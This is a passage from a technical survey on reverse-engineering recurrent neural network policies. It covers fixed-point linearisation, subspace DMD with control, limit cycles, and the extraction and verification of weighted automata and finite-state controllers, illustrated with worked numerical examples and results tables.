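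The hidden puck moves at an almost constant velocity between bounces, so the main thing to remember is similar to what the cart's controller needs. The student also has nonlinear layers before and after its memory, so although its 64 decay rates are easy to read, what each variable stores depends on the layer that feeds it. The students learned from the teacher's actions without access to its hidden state, so their success is evidence that a linear memory is enough for this task, but not that the teacher's memory is linear.

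## Internal recordings: models fitted to the hidden state

An analyst with a copy of a trained network can record its activations as well as its observations and actions, and so doesn't need to infer a state from behaviour. For a linear network, regressing each hidden state on the previous one and the current observation gives the recurrent and input weights in the network's own coordinates, which models of inputs and outputs can't determine. The analyst can also check a surrogate by comparing the activations it predicts with the actual ones.

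A recording still covers only the directions in which the hidden state moves. In Ger and Barak's rank-one network, the 100 activations stay in a plane, so a recording shows only how the weight matrix W acts within that plane. One established method works directly from the weights, which contain the information the recording misses.

### Linearisation around fixed points

Let F(h, u) be the network's next hidden state when the present one is h and the input is u. To find the fixed points for a chosen input u*, usually zero, the analyst starts from recorded hidden states and adjusts them numerically to reduce

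‖h − F(h, u*)‖²

A value of zero means a fixed point, and a small value means a slow point, where the network drifts only gradually. Near a point h* of either kind, the network behaves approximately like

h(t) − h* ≈ J [h(t−1) − h*] + G [o(t) − u*]

where J and G contain the derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state and the input. This is a linear state-space model, but its matrices come from the weights instead of a fit.

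Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, credit the method to Sussillo and Barak. The Hartman-Grobman theorem supports the method by guaranteeing that the nonlinear motion has the same qualitative form as the linear one near a fixed point where no eigenvalue of J has magnitude exactly 1. Networks that store information for a long time often have an eigenvalue very close to 1, which puts them close to the case the theorem excludes. Smith and colleagues write that this hasn't caused major problems in practice.

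A single unit is enough to show where the approximation fails. Let

z(t) = tanh(1.5 z(t−1) + o(t))

With no input, the unit has fixed points at 0 and ±0.859. The eigenvalue at 0 is 1.5, so the state moves away from that point. It is 0.39 at ±0.859, and nearby states converge to those points. The unit can therefore store one bit. Starting from 0.1, the state moves through 0.149, 0.220, 0.318, 0.444, 0.582 and 0.703 and settles at 0.859. The linear model around 0 gives 0.150, 0.225, 0.338, 0.506, 0.759 and 1.139, and its values keep growing without limit.

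Switching to the model of the nearest fixed point stops this growth but leaves large errors between the points. At z = 0.429, halfway between two of them, the model around zero predicts 0.644 for the next step and the model around 0.859 predicts 0.689, but the unit moves to 0.568. In a network with many units, the nearest fixed point may also be the wrong one to use, because distance in the hidden state doesn't determine where the network is heading. These errors add up in simulation, so earlier studies restarted the linear model from the true hidden state at every step.

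The fixed points also depend on the input. A constant input above 0.208 removes two of the unit's three fixed points. A controller's observations change as it runs, so an analysis at zero input may describe fixed points that don't exist during operation.

### Training a network together with its surrogate

Smith and colleagues tried to repair the method by training the network and a switching linear surrogate at the same time. The surrogate, which they call a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, has its own hidden state s(t). At every step, a small feedforward network takes s(t−1) and returns a point e(t) around which to linearise. The surrogate then updates its state with the recurrent network's derivatives at that point:

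s(t) − e(t) = J(e(t)) [s(t−1) − e(t)] + G(e(t)) [o(t) − u*]

This replaces the search for fixed points after training and the rule of choosing the nearest one. The feedforward network can return any point, so the surrogate can vary its linear model continuously without more parameters.

The training objective contains the task errors of the network and the surrogate, plus two penalties:

Σ ‖e(t) − F(e(t), u*)‖² and Σ ‖s(t) − h(t)‖²

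The left penalty keeps the expansion points close to fixed points of the network, and the right one keeps the two hidden states close to each other. In both synthetic tasks, the penalties had weights of 100 and 10, compared with 1 to 3 for the task errors.

In the memory task, a 100-unit GRU receives −1, 0 or +1 on each of three channels and must output the last nonzero value of each. The surrogate switched between eight clusters of expansion points, one for each combination of stored values. In the integration task, a 128-unit network receives two noisy signals and a context input, and outputs the running sum of whichever signal the context selects. In either context, one eigenvalue was 1, which preserves the sum, and the other modes decayed quickly. The corresponding left eigenvector determines which input enters the sum, and was almost perpendicular to the irrelevant signal. When the context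 changes, the network moves to a different set of fixed points, where this eigenvector lets the other signal into the sum.

Smith and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states, divided by the size of the actual one. Over ten training runs, the switching surrogate had a much lower average error than conventional linearisation on both tasks, even though it simulated whole 25-step trials while the conventional method started each prediction from the true previous state.

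However, the switching surrogate approximated a network trained to be easy to linearise, while the conventional method had to approximate an ordinary one. In the memory task, co-training clearly changed the network. The ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for the eight stored combinations and saddle points between them, while the co-trained GRU had only marginally stable points, with eigenvalues close to 1. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task, its fixed points changed in the same way. In the integration task, the two kinds of network had similar solutions.

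Co-training is therefore a way to build a more interpretable network, which may not explain an existing one. An analyst could keep an existing controller's weights fixed and train only the feedforward network that selects expansion points. The error would then measure how well switching between fixed points describes that controller. Neither synthetic task included a plant, so the surrogate's errors couldn't change its later inputs as they would in closed loop.

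### Why a partial recording distorts the input matrix

Regression on recorded activations avoids the search for fixed points, and dynamic mode decomposition with control is the usual choice. It works if the recording contains the whole state. Huang and colleagues show what goes wrong if it doesn't. Let x be the recorded part of the state and y the rest:

x(t+1) = A₁₁ x(t) + A₁₂ y(t) + B₁ o(t)

y(t+1) = A₂₁ x(t) + A₂₂ y(t) + B₂ o(t)

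Since y is missing from the data, analysts usually add delayed observations and activations to the regression. Substituting the second equation into itself repeatedly shows what the coefficients then contain. An observation from i steps before the present one influences x(t+1) through y with weight

A₁₂ A₂₂ⁱ⁻¹ B₂

The fitted input matrix therefore depends on A₂₂, which describes how the unrecorded part evolves on its own. In the earlier chain of two units, only the second receives the observation and only the first is recorded. Suppose the regression uses the first unit's present value and a long history of observations. If the second unit has a decay factor of 0.5, the weights on the observations, from newest to oldest, are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. With a decay factor of 0.9, they are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The fitted input matrices differ even though both networks receive the observation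 in the same place and with the same strength.

This problem can also arise in artificial networks, even though an analyst can record every unit, because analysts often reduce the activations to a few principal components before fitting. The discarded components then become an unrecorded part of the state, and if they influence the retained ones, the same bias appears.

Huang and colleagues' Subspace DMDc adds delayed values or nonlinear functions of the recording to it, then applies N4SID or MOESP to estimate a state that can include unrecorded variables. Older observations act only through that state, so their effects no longer enter the input matrix.

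### The synthetic test

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the four simulated systems that combine two update matrices with two input matrices. They ran each system four times with different inputs and starting states, then calculated the distances between all 16 fitted models. A silhouette score measures how well these distances separate the groups. If a is a model's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a)/max(a, b). For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 1, the score is 0.8.

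| Method | Grouping by update matrix | Grouping by input matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic mode decomposition, no input | 0.60 | not applicable |
| Dynamic mode decomposition with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one random seed, but Subspace DMDc also gave the best separation across 100 seeds. Huang and colleagues point out that even a score of 0.7 can mean that the groups don't overlap. So the ordinary method is only modestly weak on the update matrix, where it scored 0.68, but it fails on the input matrix, where it scored 0.19. In further tests that recorded two variables from systems of up to 1,000 variables, the subspace method still compared inputs reliably, but its comparison of states gradually worsened.

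The task was easier than it appears from the scores. The slowest eigenvalues of the two update matrices had magnitudes of 0.92 and 0.82, or half-lives of 8.3 and 3.5 steps. Each system had a single input, so each input matrix was a single column. A rotation can align any two columns except for their length, and the researchers drew the two columns from distributions of different widths, so a method could tell them apart largely by length. The test shows that the subspace method can avoid mixing input and recurrence, but it doesn't measure how accurately the method recovers individual entries or eigenvalues.

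### Fifteen agents in an odour plume

The method's main application to recurrent policies uses a simulated fly that must find the source of an odour. Wind carries the odour in separate puffs, so the fly often smells nothing and must rely on memory. At every step it receives the two components of the wind direction and the local odour concentration, then sets its turning rate and forward speed. Huang and colleagues trained 15 agents with ordinary recurrent networks and compared the five best with the five worst. The best reached the source in 20% to 65% of 200 test episodes, while the worst never did.

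The input-driven dynamics of the best agents were significantly more similar to one another than to those of the worst agents. The intrinsic dynamics, described by the matrix A, did not differ significantly between the groups. The singular values of the input matrix B also fell more slowly in the best agents, so the observations affected more directions of the hidden state. Huang and colleagues conclude that success depends on how the agent responds to wind and odour, and suggest that unsuccessful agents each fail in a different way.

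Behaviour may explain part of this difference. An agent that loses the plume detects almost no odour, so a recording of its own flights contains little information about how its network responds to odour. The fitted B would then show a weak or erratic response to odour even if the network responded normally. Feeding the same sequence of observations to all ten networks would remove this effect, and this test is easy to run with artificial agents.

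The lack of a significant difference in intrinsic dynamics is also only weak evidence that the two groups have the same dynamics. With five agents in each group, there are only ten pairs within a group and 25 between groups, and the pairs aren't independent because they share agents. The comparison also excludes the five agents with intermediate performance.

The fitted models weren't compact either. Huang and colleagues used 40 delays and 50 state variables, so the matrix A alone has 2,500 entries. They chose these settings partly by comparing the model's prediction error with the error from repeating the last value, which the study of the walking robot Cassie did not do. A model this large can be useful for comparing agents, but reading its entries directly reveals little.

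Huang and colleagues state that the method needs inputs that excite all the relevant parts of the state and are not a linear function of it. The second condition is probably met in a turbulent plume, where the odour depends on much more than the agent's memory. The method also assumes that inputs add to the state, but the gates in an LSTM or a GRU multiply the stored values by numbers that depend on the input. The context signal in Smith and colleagues' integration task also changes how the network treats its other inputs. A single pair of matrices A and B can only average over these effects.

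### Similar operators and faithful operators

A small distance between two fitted models doesn't show that either describes its network correctly. For example, the best linear update for the clipping unit z(t+1) = 0.9 f(z(t)) + o(t) has an eigenvalue of about 0.6 when the inputs are large. Two copies of this unit, recorded under the same conditions, give the same wrong eigenvalue and therefore a distance of zero. If one copy receives small inputs, its fitted eigenvalue is 0.9, and the distance grows even though the two units are identical.

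One of Huang and colleagues' experiments shows the difference between comparing models and validating them. They recorded a 64-unit network at 20 points while it was being trained to move a simulated point mass towards random targets with four muscles. They calculated the distances between the 20 fitted models, then repeated the analysis with other input signals in place of the true observations. The distances between the intrinsic dynamics remained strongly correlated with the original ones, even when the substitute inputs were random numbers.

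This helps researchers who want to compare brain recordings without knowing the exact inputs. But a model fitted with random inputs can't describe how the network uses its observations, so distances can agree even when the models aren't faithful. Huang and colleagues accept this when they write that informative comparisons don't need near-perfect estimates. Testing whether an operator is faithful requires using it to predict the network's behavior, such as its hidden states in new episodes or after a small perturbation.

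### Limit cycles in recurrent policies

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a push of this kind as part of their evidence in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained recurrent policies on mazes and on video games with randomly generated levels. Each policy played the same level several times in a row. After each episode, the environment returned to its starting position but the policy kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the level.

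In the maze task, for example, the agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it on a 10-by-10 grid. It explores until it finds the goal, then settles on a route and repeats it. Its hidden state also settles into a closed loop, which it retraces in every episode. Li and colleagues found such loops in ordinary recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models, and after training with either policy gradients or evolution strategies.

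A limit cycle is an isolated closed path to which the system returns after a small disturbance. To test for one, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations from slightly different states and measured whether the gap between them shrank over 1,000 steps. It shrank in the trained policies and grew in randomly initialised ones. The gap took much longer to shrink in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games with moving opponents or prey, where the observations repeat less regularly.

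Li and colleagues also linearised a GRU at 50 successive states of its loop, and all the eigenvalues indicated local stability. This is weaker evidence than the paired simulations, because a sequence of stable matrices can still amplify a disturbance. For example, the matrices [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5] each have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, yet alternating between them makes some disturbances grow about 4.5-fold every two steps.

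### Why a stable linear model has no limit cycle

The cycles that Li and colleagues describe belong to the joint state of policy and environment, which has no outside input once the level is fixed. Suppose a linear model of this joint system, x(t+1) = P x(t) + c, has a periodic path. The average of x over one period is a fixed point of the model. Let d(t) be the deviation from that point, so that d(t+1) = P d(t). Because this equation is linear, multiplying d by any positive constant gives another periodic path. The model therefore has loops of every size, and none of them is isolated. If all eigenvalues of P have magnitudes below 1, every deviation shrinks to zero and there are no loops.

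A simple oscillator shows what this means for a surrogate. Its state turns by 90 degrees at each step, while its distance r from the centre changes to

r (1.25 − 0.25 r²)

The circle with r = 1 is a limit cycle. After a push to r = 1.1, r falls to 1.042, then 1.020, and continues towards 1. A model with P = [0, −1; 1, 0] perfectly fits a recording of only the undisturbed cycle, but after the same push it stays at r = 1.1 forever. If the recording also includes returns from larger circles, the fitted eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, and the simulated motion dies out.

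Lifting can avoid the problem. The sine and cosine of the angle around the loop evolve linearly, and for any real state they lie on a circle of radius 1, so the linear model's other loops never occur. A switching linear model can also have a true limit cycle, because the switches make it nonlinear.

A closed loop in the hidden state doesn't rule out a linear surrogate of the policy alone, however, because that surrogate receives observations as input. A stable linear model that receives a repeating sequence of observations settles into a repeating response and returns to it after a push. The order-one controller of the cart would do this. Connected to a real environment, it might also take part in a limit cycle, with the nonlinearity coming from the environment's walls and resets.

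In another experiment, Li and colleagues started a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same repeating sequence of observations each time. The hidden states settled on many different loops. In a stable linear model, the effect of the starting state disappears, so all 100,000 runs would have ended on the same loop. An eigenvalue of magnitude 1 would allow more than one loop, but the loops would form a continuous family rather than separate attractors.

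Most of these loops couldn't occur in the actual task, because the policy's actions on them didn't match the actions that had produced the observations. Li and colleagues call these mismatched loops "ghost orbits". The loops whose actions did match formed small, separate clusters. Only a trained policy produced self-sustaining loops, which also counters the objection that a repeating environment would force any network into a loop.

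The policy seems to remember its route by its choice of loop. Loops for similar routes lay close together in the hidden state. For a Mamba policy in the maze, the distances between loops and the distances between routes had a correlation of 0.95. Li and colleagues also implanted parts of a settled hidden state at the start of a trial. Agents usually needed about 250 steps to find and settle on a good route, but only about 50 when the implant preserved just the directions most closely related to the route.

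An analyst can still use linear models near one loop. Linearising at each step of the loop gives a sequence of matrices, and their product describes how a small deviation changes over one full cycle. If every step shrinks all deviations by 5%, a 20-step cycle reduces them to 36% of their original size. The result applies to one route in one level, so a surrogate of the whole policy would need many such models and a rule for choosing between them. All of this evidence comes from episodic tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that policies for continuous tasks may instead settle on fixed points or chaotic motion.

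### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong dynamics

The simple oscillator shows that a model can reconstruct a recording perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath, 2022) measured how often this happens when the fitted models are neural networks. It used simulated systems, whose true states were known. None was a policy, and none received inputs.

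In the main test, the true system was the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic set of equations with three variables. The researchers converted its state into the firing rates of ten artificial neurons and drew random spike counts from those rates. They then trained models to reconstruct the rates from 70-step segments of spikes. One type of model used a GRU to calculate each new state. The other used a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a feedforward network calculates how fast the state changes, and the change is added to the previous state.

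Versteeg and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The rate R² measures how well the model reproduces the true firing rates. The state R² is the share of the variance in the model's state explained by a linear function of the true state plus a constant. A model with dynamics that the true system lacks can have a high rate R² but a low state R².

The neural ODE with three state variables had a state R² of 0.94. A GRU needed ten state variables to reconstruct the rates equally well, and no GRU had a state R² above 0.69. At least 31% of the variance in each GRU's state therefore had no linear counterpart in the true system. The larger GRUs had the right number of fixed points, but the eigenvalues showed that these points attracted the state along many directions that didn't exist in the true system.

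Further tests traced the neural ODE's advantage to two features. The network that updates its state can be any size, regardless of the number of state variables, whereas a GRU with three state variables has only three units. It also computes each new state by adding a change to the old one. Removing either feature worsened the reconstruction by a similar amount, while replacing continuous time with fixed steps made little difference.

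For the Lorenz system, which also has three variables, neural ODEs with five and ten state variables reconstructed the data better than the one with three, so selecting the model by its reconstruction would have overestimated the order. For the Rössler system, every model missed a fixed point that lay far from the recorded trajectories, and a better architecture can't make up for missing data from that part of the state space.

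The state R² is also limited because it depends on the units of the model's state variables. Suppose a surrogate has two variables with equal variance, one that matches the true state and one that is unrelated to it and does not affect the output. The state R² is 0.5. Dividing the unrelated variable by ten raises the R² to 0.99 without changing the model's behavior. Comparing eigenvalues as well, as Versteeg and colleagues did at the fixed points, avoids this problem.

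The study is from 2022 and compares only two families of models, so it doesn't show how newer architectures would perform. In 2025, Versteeg and a larger group published the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which provides simulated datasets and quality metrics for dynamical models of neural activity. Huang and colleagues list the benchmark among works that have used Dynamical Similarity Analysis, the predecessor of their method.

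Neuroscientists need such simulations because they can't observe the complete state of a brain. A trained policy's true state is its hidden state, which can be recorded. An analyst who fits a surrogate to the policy's observations and actions can therefore calculate the surrogate's state R² against the recorded activations.

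## Discrete surrogates: automata extracted from recurrent networks

A single pair of matrices A and B can't describe a controller whose observations change how its memory updates. If the observations are symbols, such as "door open" and "door closed", a surrogate can have a separate update matrix for each symbol. This model is called a weighted automaton, and an analyst can recover it from inputs and outputs with a version of the Hankel method used for linear models. A finite-state machine also makes the memory discrete, limiting it to a finite number of states.

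### A Hankel matrix of strings

Suppose a controller has one memory, which starts at zero, and receives one of two symbols at each step. The symbol s adds 1 to the memory, and r halves it. The action equals the memory after the latest symbol, so the string ssr gives an action of 1.

No linear state-space model of any order can reproduce this controller. In a linear model the effects of successive observations add, so replacing the last s with r would change the action by the same amount whatever came before. Here the replacement lowers the action by 1.5 after an s (from 2 to 0.5) but by 1 after an r (from 1 to 0).

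A weighted automaton with n states consists of a vector of initial weights α₀, a vector of final weights α_f, and an n by n matrix M for each symbol. Its output for a string is the product

f(σ₁σ₂…σₖ) = α₀ᵀ M(σ₁) M(σ₂) … M(σₖ) α_f

To find these matrices, the analyst chooses some prefixes u and suffixes v, joins each pair, and records the controller's output for the combined string. These outputs form a Hankel matrix with entries H(u, v) = f(uv). With only one symbol, a string is determined by its length, and this is the ordinary Hankel matrix of a linear model. As with linear models, a weighted automaton can compute f only if the complete matrix has finite rank, and the rank is the smallest number of states that suffices (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018, *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*).

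For the example, let both the prefixes and the suffixes be the empty string and s. The answers are

H = [0, 1; 1, 2]

Two further matrices contain the answers when s or r stands between prefix and suffix:

H_s = [1, 2; 2, 3], H_r = [0, 1; 0.5, 1.5]

The determinant of H is −1, so the automaton needs at least two states. The next step is to factor H into a product PS, usually by singular value decomposition. Here we can simply take P = H and let S be the identity. The update matrices are then M(σ) = P⁻¹H_σS⁻¹, which gives

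M(s) = [0, −1; 1, 2], M(r) = [0.5, −0.5; 0, 1]

The initial weights are the first row of H, [0, 1], and the final weights are [1; 0]. The string srr is not among the eight used to build these matrices, so it can serve as a test. The automaton correctly outputs 0.25 for it.

The automaton's two state variables are the present action and the action that would follow if the next symbol were s. The controller stores only m, which the automaton represents as the pair (m, m + 1). A different factorisation of H would give a different pair, so the state coordinates of a weighted automaton are not unique, just as in a linear model.

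### Extraction from networks that predict symbols

Ayache and colleagues applied this method to recurrent networks using only their inputs and outputs. Their networks had two GRU layers and predicted the next symbol in a sequence, so they weren't controllers.

The main data were 48 synthetic problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata from example strings. Their alphabets have 4 to 23 symbols, and the machines that generated the strings have 6 to 73 states. There were also two real datasets, one containing the letters of English verbs and the other discretised fuel readings from trucks.

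For each network, Ayache and colleagues built Hankel matrices from hundreds of randomly generated prefixes and suffixes, then tried ranks from 1 to 100. They used two main measures of agreement between the network and the automaton. The first was the ratio of the network's perplexity to the automaton's, where lower perplexity means better prediction of whole strings. This ratio was close to 1 on all but two of the synthetic problems, where it fell to 0.37 and 0.75. The second was NDCG₅, which compares the two models' rankings of the five most likely next symbols and has a perfect score of 1. It was above 0.8 on about 70% of the problems.

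The two measures can give very different results. On problem 34, the best perplexity ratio was 0.999, but the best ranking score was only 0.57. The automaton also gave 41% of test strings a negative probability, which the researchers replaced with 10⁻³⁰. Such errors barely affect perplexity, which weights each string by its probability. The ranking score is more relevant for a surrogate of a controller because it measures agreement step by step. Both scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best result over many ranks and matrix sizes.

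Low ranks often worked well, and one five-state automaton scored 0.998 on both measures. But even a small weighted automaton is harder to read than a flow chart, because it occupies all its states at once, with weights that can be negative.

### The networks that weighted automata match exactly

A year later, Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved which recurrent networks are equivalent to weighted automata. In a second-order network, the update multiplies each entry of the input by each entry of the hidden state. Without a nonlinear activation function, it reads

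h(t) = Σᵢ oᵢ(t) Aᵢ h(t−1)

If the input is a vector with a 1 for the current symbol and 0 elsewhere, only one matrix Aᵢ remains in the sum. The network therefore applies one matrix per symbol, as a weighted automaton does. By the theorem, every such network with n hidden units has an equivalent automaton with n states, and vice versa.

The theorem doesn't cover the GRUs in the 2018 experiments, whose updates are nonlinear, so their close match with automata is an empirical result.

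The second-order update also accepts continuous inputs, for which Rabusseau's group developed a provably consistent learning algorithm. If the input and the hidden state each include a constant 1, the model contains the linear state-space model as a special case and adds products of state and input. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, later found additional structure in the Hankel matrix that makes the calculation much faster for large matrices, and added tests on real data.

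### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Most policies receive images or measurements instead of symbols. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, therefore learn a set of symbols from the network's own activations. Their method, quantized bottleneck insertion, has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation.
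2. Train two autoencoders, one for the hidden states and one for the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Here each entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that all memory and all observations pass through the codes. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
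4. Run the new network, treat each distinct code as one state or one observation symbol, and record every transition in a table.
5. Merge states and symbols that the table doesn't require to be separate. This step is called minimisation.

The extracted automaton is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action. Its states come from the network's hidden state, unlike those of a surrogate fitted to behaviour.

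Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged. The units also use the activation function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0, making the value 0 easier to learn.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on three small tasks whose minimal machines they knew. They tried four combinations of code lengths for each task and recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the remaining case, the policy's accuracy fell to 98% and the minimised machine had 50 states instead of 10. A few wrong transitions can thus make a controller's memory appear much larger than it is.

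They then applied it to policies for six Atari games. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of code lengths.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
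| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the machine didn't and ran out of time. This situation is rare in the recordings, so reconstructing it badly adds little to the autoencoders' training error, but it lowers the score by almost half.

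The small machines seemed to show how the policies used memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had a single observation symbol, so their actions depended only on the time step. In Pong, each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state. Koul's group concluded that this policy reacted to the current image and needed no memory.

### How minimisation can mislead

Two members of the same group soon questioned the last step, minimisation. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) object that it merges states with different meanings. In their minimal machine for Pong, for example, images from very different moments of play all led to the same state.

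A three-step routine shows how this happens. Suppose a policy repeats the actions left, left, right, and sees a different image at each step. The recorded table is

| State | Action | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | left | go to S₂ | – | – |
| S₂ | left | – | go to S₃ | – |
| S₃ | right | – | – | go to S₁ |

The blanks are transitions that never occurred, and the minimisation algorithm can fill them in freely. S₁ and S₂ have the same action and no conflicting entries, so it merges them. The merged state returns to itself after image 1 and moves to S₃ after image 2. Both machines produce the same recorded behaviour, but the original follows a fixed sequence, while the smaller one's next state appears to depend on the image.

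Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead and look for decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. They collapse chains without decision points into single arrows, which shortens the diagram but doesn't change the machine. Then they remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and keep each removal unless the score falls beyond a set limit. The table compares this pruning with minimisation for some of their policies. Each cell gives the number of states, the number of decision points and the score.

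| Task | Full machine | After pruning | After minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 / 0 / 100 | 1,274 / 0 / 100 | 19 / 19 / 100 |
| Pong | 384 / 2 / 21 | 271 / 0 / 21 | 4 / 4 / 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 / 102 / 1,820 | 1,314 / 0 / 1,820 | 30 / 30 / 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 12 / 9 / −77.1 | 4 / 2 / −80.7 | 3 / 3 / −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 / 249 / 204.9 | 1,321 / 230 / 197.3 | 19 / 19 / 147 |

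Boxing is the clearest case of minimization misrepresenting how observations affect the actions. The full machine is one long sequence with no decision points, while every state of the minimal machine is a decision point, even though both machines earn the same score.

In Pong, the reduced diagram had one decision point, at the start of each rally, where the machine entered one of three loops. The images that led to different loops were almost identical, differing because the ball starts from a slightly different position in odd and even rounds. Pruning left only one loop, and the policy still won every point. In all seven Atari games, the pruned policies did not use the observations at all, with no loss of score.

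This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the earlier one about Pong, which described a policy that reacts to images and needs no memory. The two studies trained separate networks, but both descriptions could fit the same recordings. The games are deterministic, so each image in a recorded game corresponds to a particular moment, and a rule based on images can give the same actions as a rule based on time. Pruning doesn't settle which rule a network uses either, because it shows only that the policy can do without an observation, and the network may still use it. In the full Pong machine, the ball's position did select the loop.

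On tasks with random starting conditions, observations mattered more. For the two-link Acrobot, the pruned machine mainly alternates between two states. It applies torque in one direction until the lower link can rise no further, then reverses. The minimal machine had fewer states, but the researchers couldn't describe it clearly. The Lunar Lander machine still had 230 decision points after pruning, too many for a concise explanation, and minimisation lowered its score from 204.9 to 147. The transition table, recorded in some episodes, evidently didn't cover every transition that new episodes required.

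### Finite-state controllers for partially observable tasks

More recent work extracts finite-state controllers mainly to verify them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, studies tasks with finitely many states, actions and observations, where observations don't fully reveal the state. Its framework, Lexpop, trains an LSTM policy by reinforcement learning, records over a million steps of the policy's behaviour and extracts a controller in one of two ways.

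The first method, Alergia, learns an automaton by arranging the recorded histories in a tree and merging two branches if a statistical test finds no difference between the actions that follow them. If the policy is equivalent to some finite-state controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the amount of data grows.

The second method, called SIG, trains another recurrent network to imitate the recorded actions. At each step, this network has to compress its memory into a choice among N nodes. If p contains its scores for the nodes, training uses

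y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

where g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. As the temperature τ falls during training, y approaches a random choice of a single node, but it remains differentiable. Afterwards, the researchers feed the network every combination of node and observation and write the results in a table. The design builds on quantized bottlenecks but avoids their rapidly growing number of codes, and it allows random changes of memory.

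SIG encodes the hidden state of the imitating network, not that of the original policy. Both methods use only recorded behaviour, so neither provides evidence about how the LSTM stores its memory.

The next table gives the results for seven tasks. Higher values are better. The values for the last three tasks are probabilities of success. The network's values come from simulation, while those of the extracted controllers are verified.

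| Task | Network | Alergia: value (nodes) | SIG: value (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

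SIG preserved the value better on the rocks and network tasks, and the two methods were similar on the rest. The researchers set an upper limit of three nodes, gave the imitating network large feedforward layers and discouraged it from relying on memory, so the three nodes don't measure the policy's memory. The node counts also can't be compared with the Atari state counts. In Lexpop's controllers, the action depends on both the node and the current observation, so a policy without memory needs only one node, whereas a Moore machine needs at least one state for every action it uses.

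Controllers with similar values can choose different actions. Two controllers that take different routes of equal length through a maze receive the same reward. The comparison between Alergia and SIG uses value, but measuring how often each controller chooses the network's action would test behavioural faithfulness more directly.

Small memories limited performance on harder tasks, where one controller had to handle a whole family of environments and was scored by its worst result. On a task with many moving obstacles, SIG's controllers averaged −86.86 and Alergia's −158.98. On another obstacle task, the performance gap between the network and SIG's controller grew as the network improved. When the researchers removed the restriction to discrete nodes, the imitating network performed as well as the original, so the limit of ten nodes caused the gap.

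### What verification proves about the network

A finite-state controller and a finite task together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. Each state of the chain pairs a task state with a controller node. Intercept-16 has about 130,000 states, so a three-node controller gives at most about 390,000 pairs. Software can then calculate the expected reward or the probability of success by solving equations, without sampling episodes.

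The result is a guarantee about the extracted controller in the modelled task, and it applies to the real system only if the model is correct. It doesn't apply to the LSTM, whose value the researchers estimated from simulations of up to about 600 steps.

Transferring the guarantee to the network would require a bound on how often the network and the extracted controller disagree, and even small rates of disagreement add up. Suppose the network's action differs from the controller's with probability 0.001 at every step. Over 600 steps, they would differ at least once in about 45% of runs. If all those runs could fail, a verified success probability of 0.99 for the controller would guarantee only 0.54 for the network. It is simpler to deploy the extracted controller and discard the network. The guarantee then applies to the controller that runs, whether or not it is faithful to the network.

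### Choosing between a discrete and a linear surrogate

A finite-state machine suits a controller that has to store a few distinct facts, such as which door is safe or which stage of a task it has reached. For example, the tanh unit with stable states at ±0.859 stores one bit. A two-state machine can represent that bit, while a stable linear model loses it over time. Discrete surrogates also suit tasks that require formal verification.

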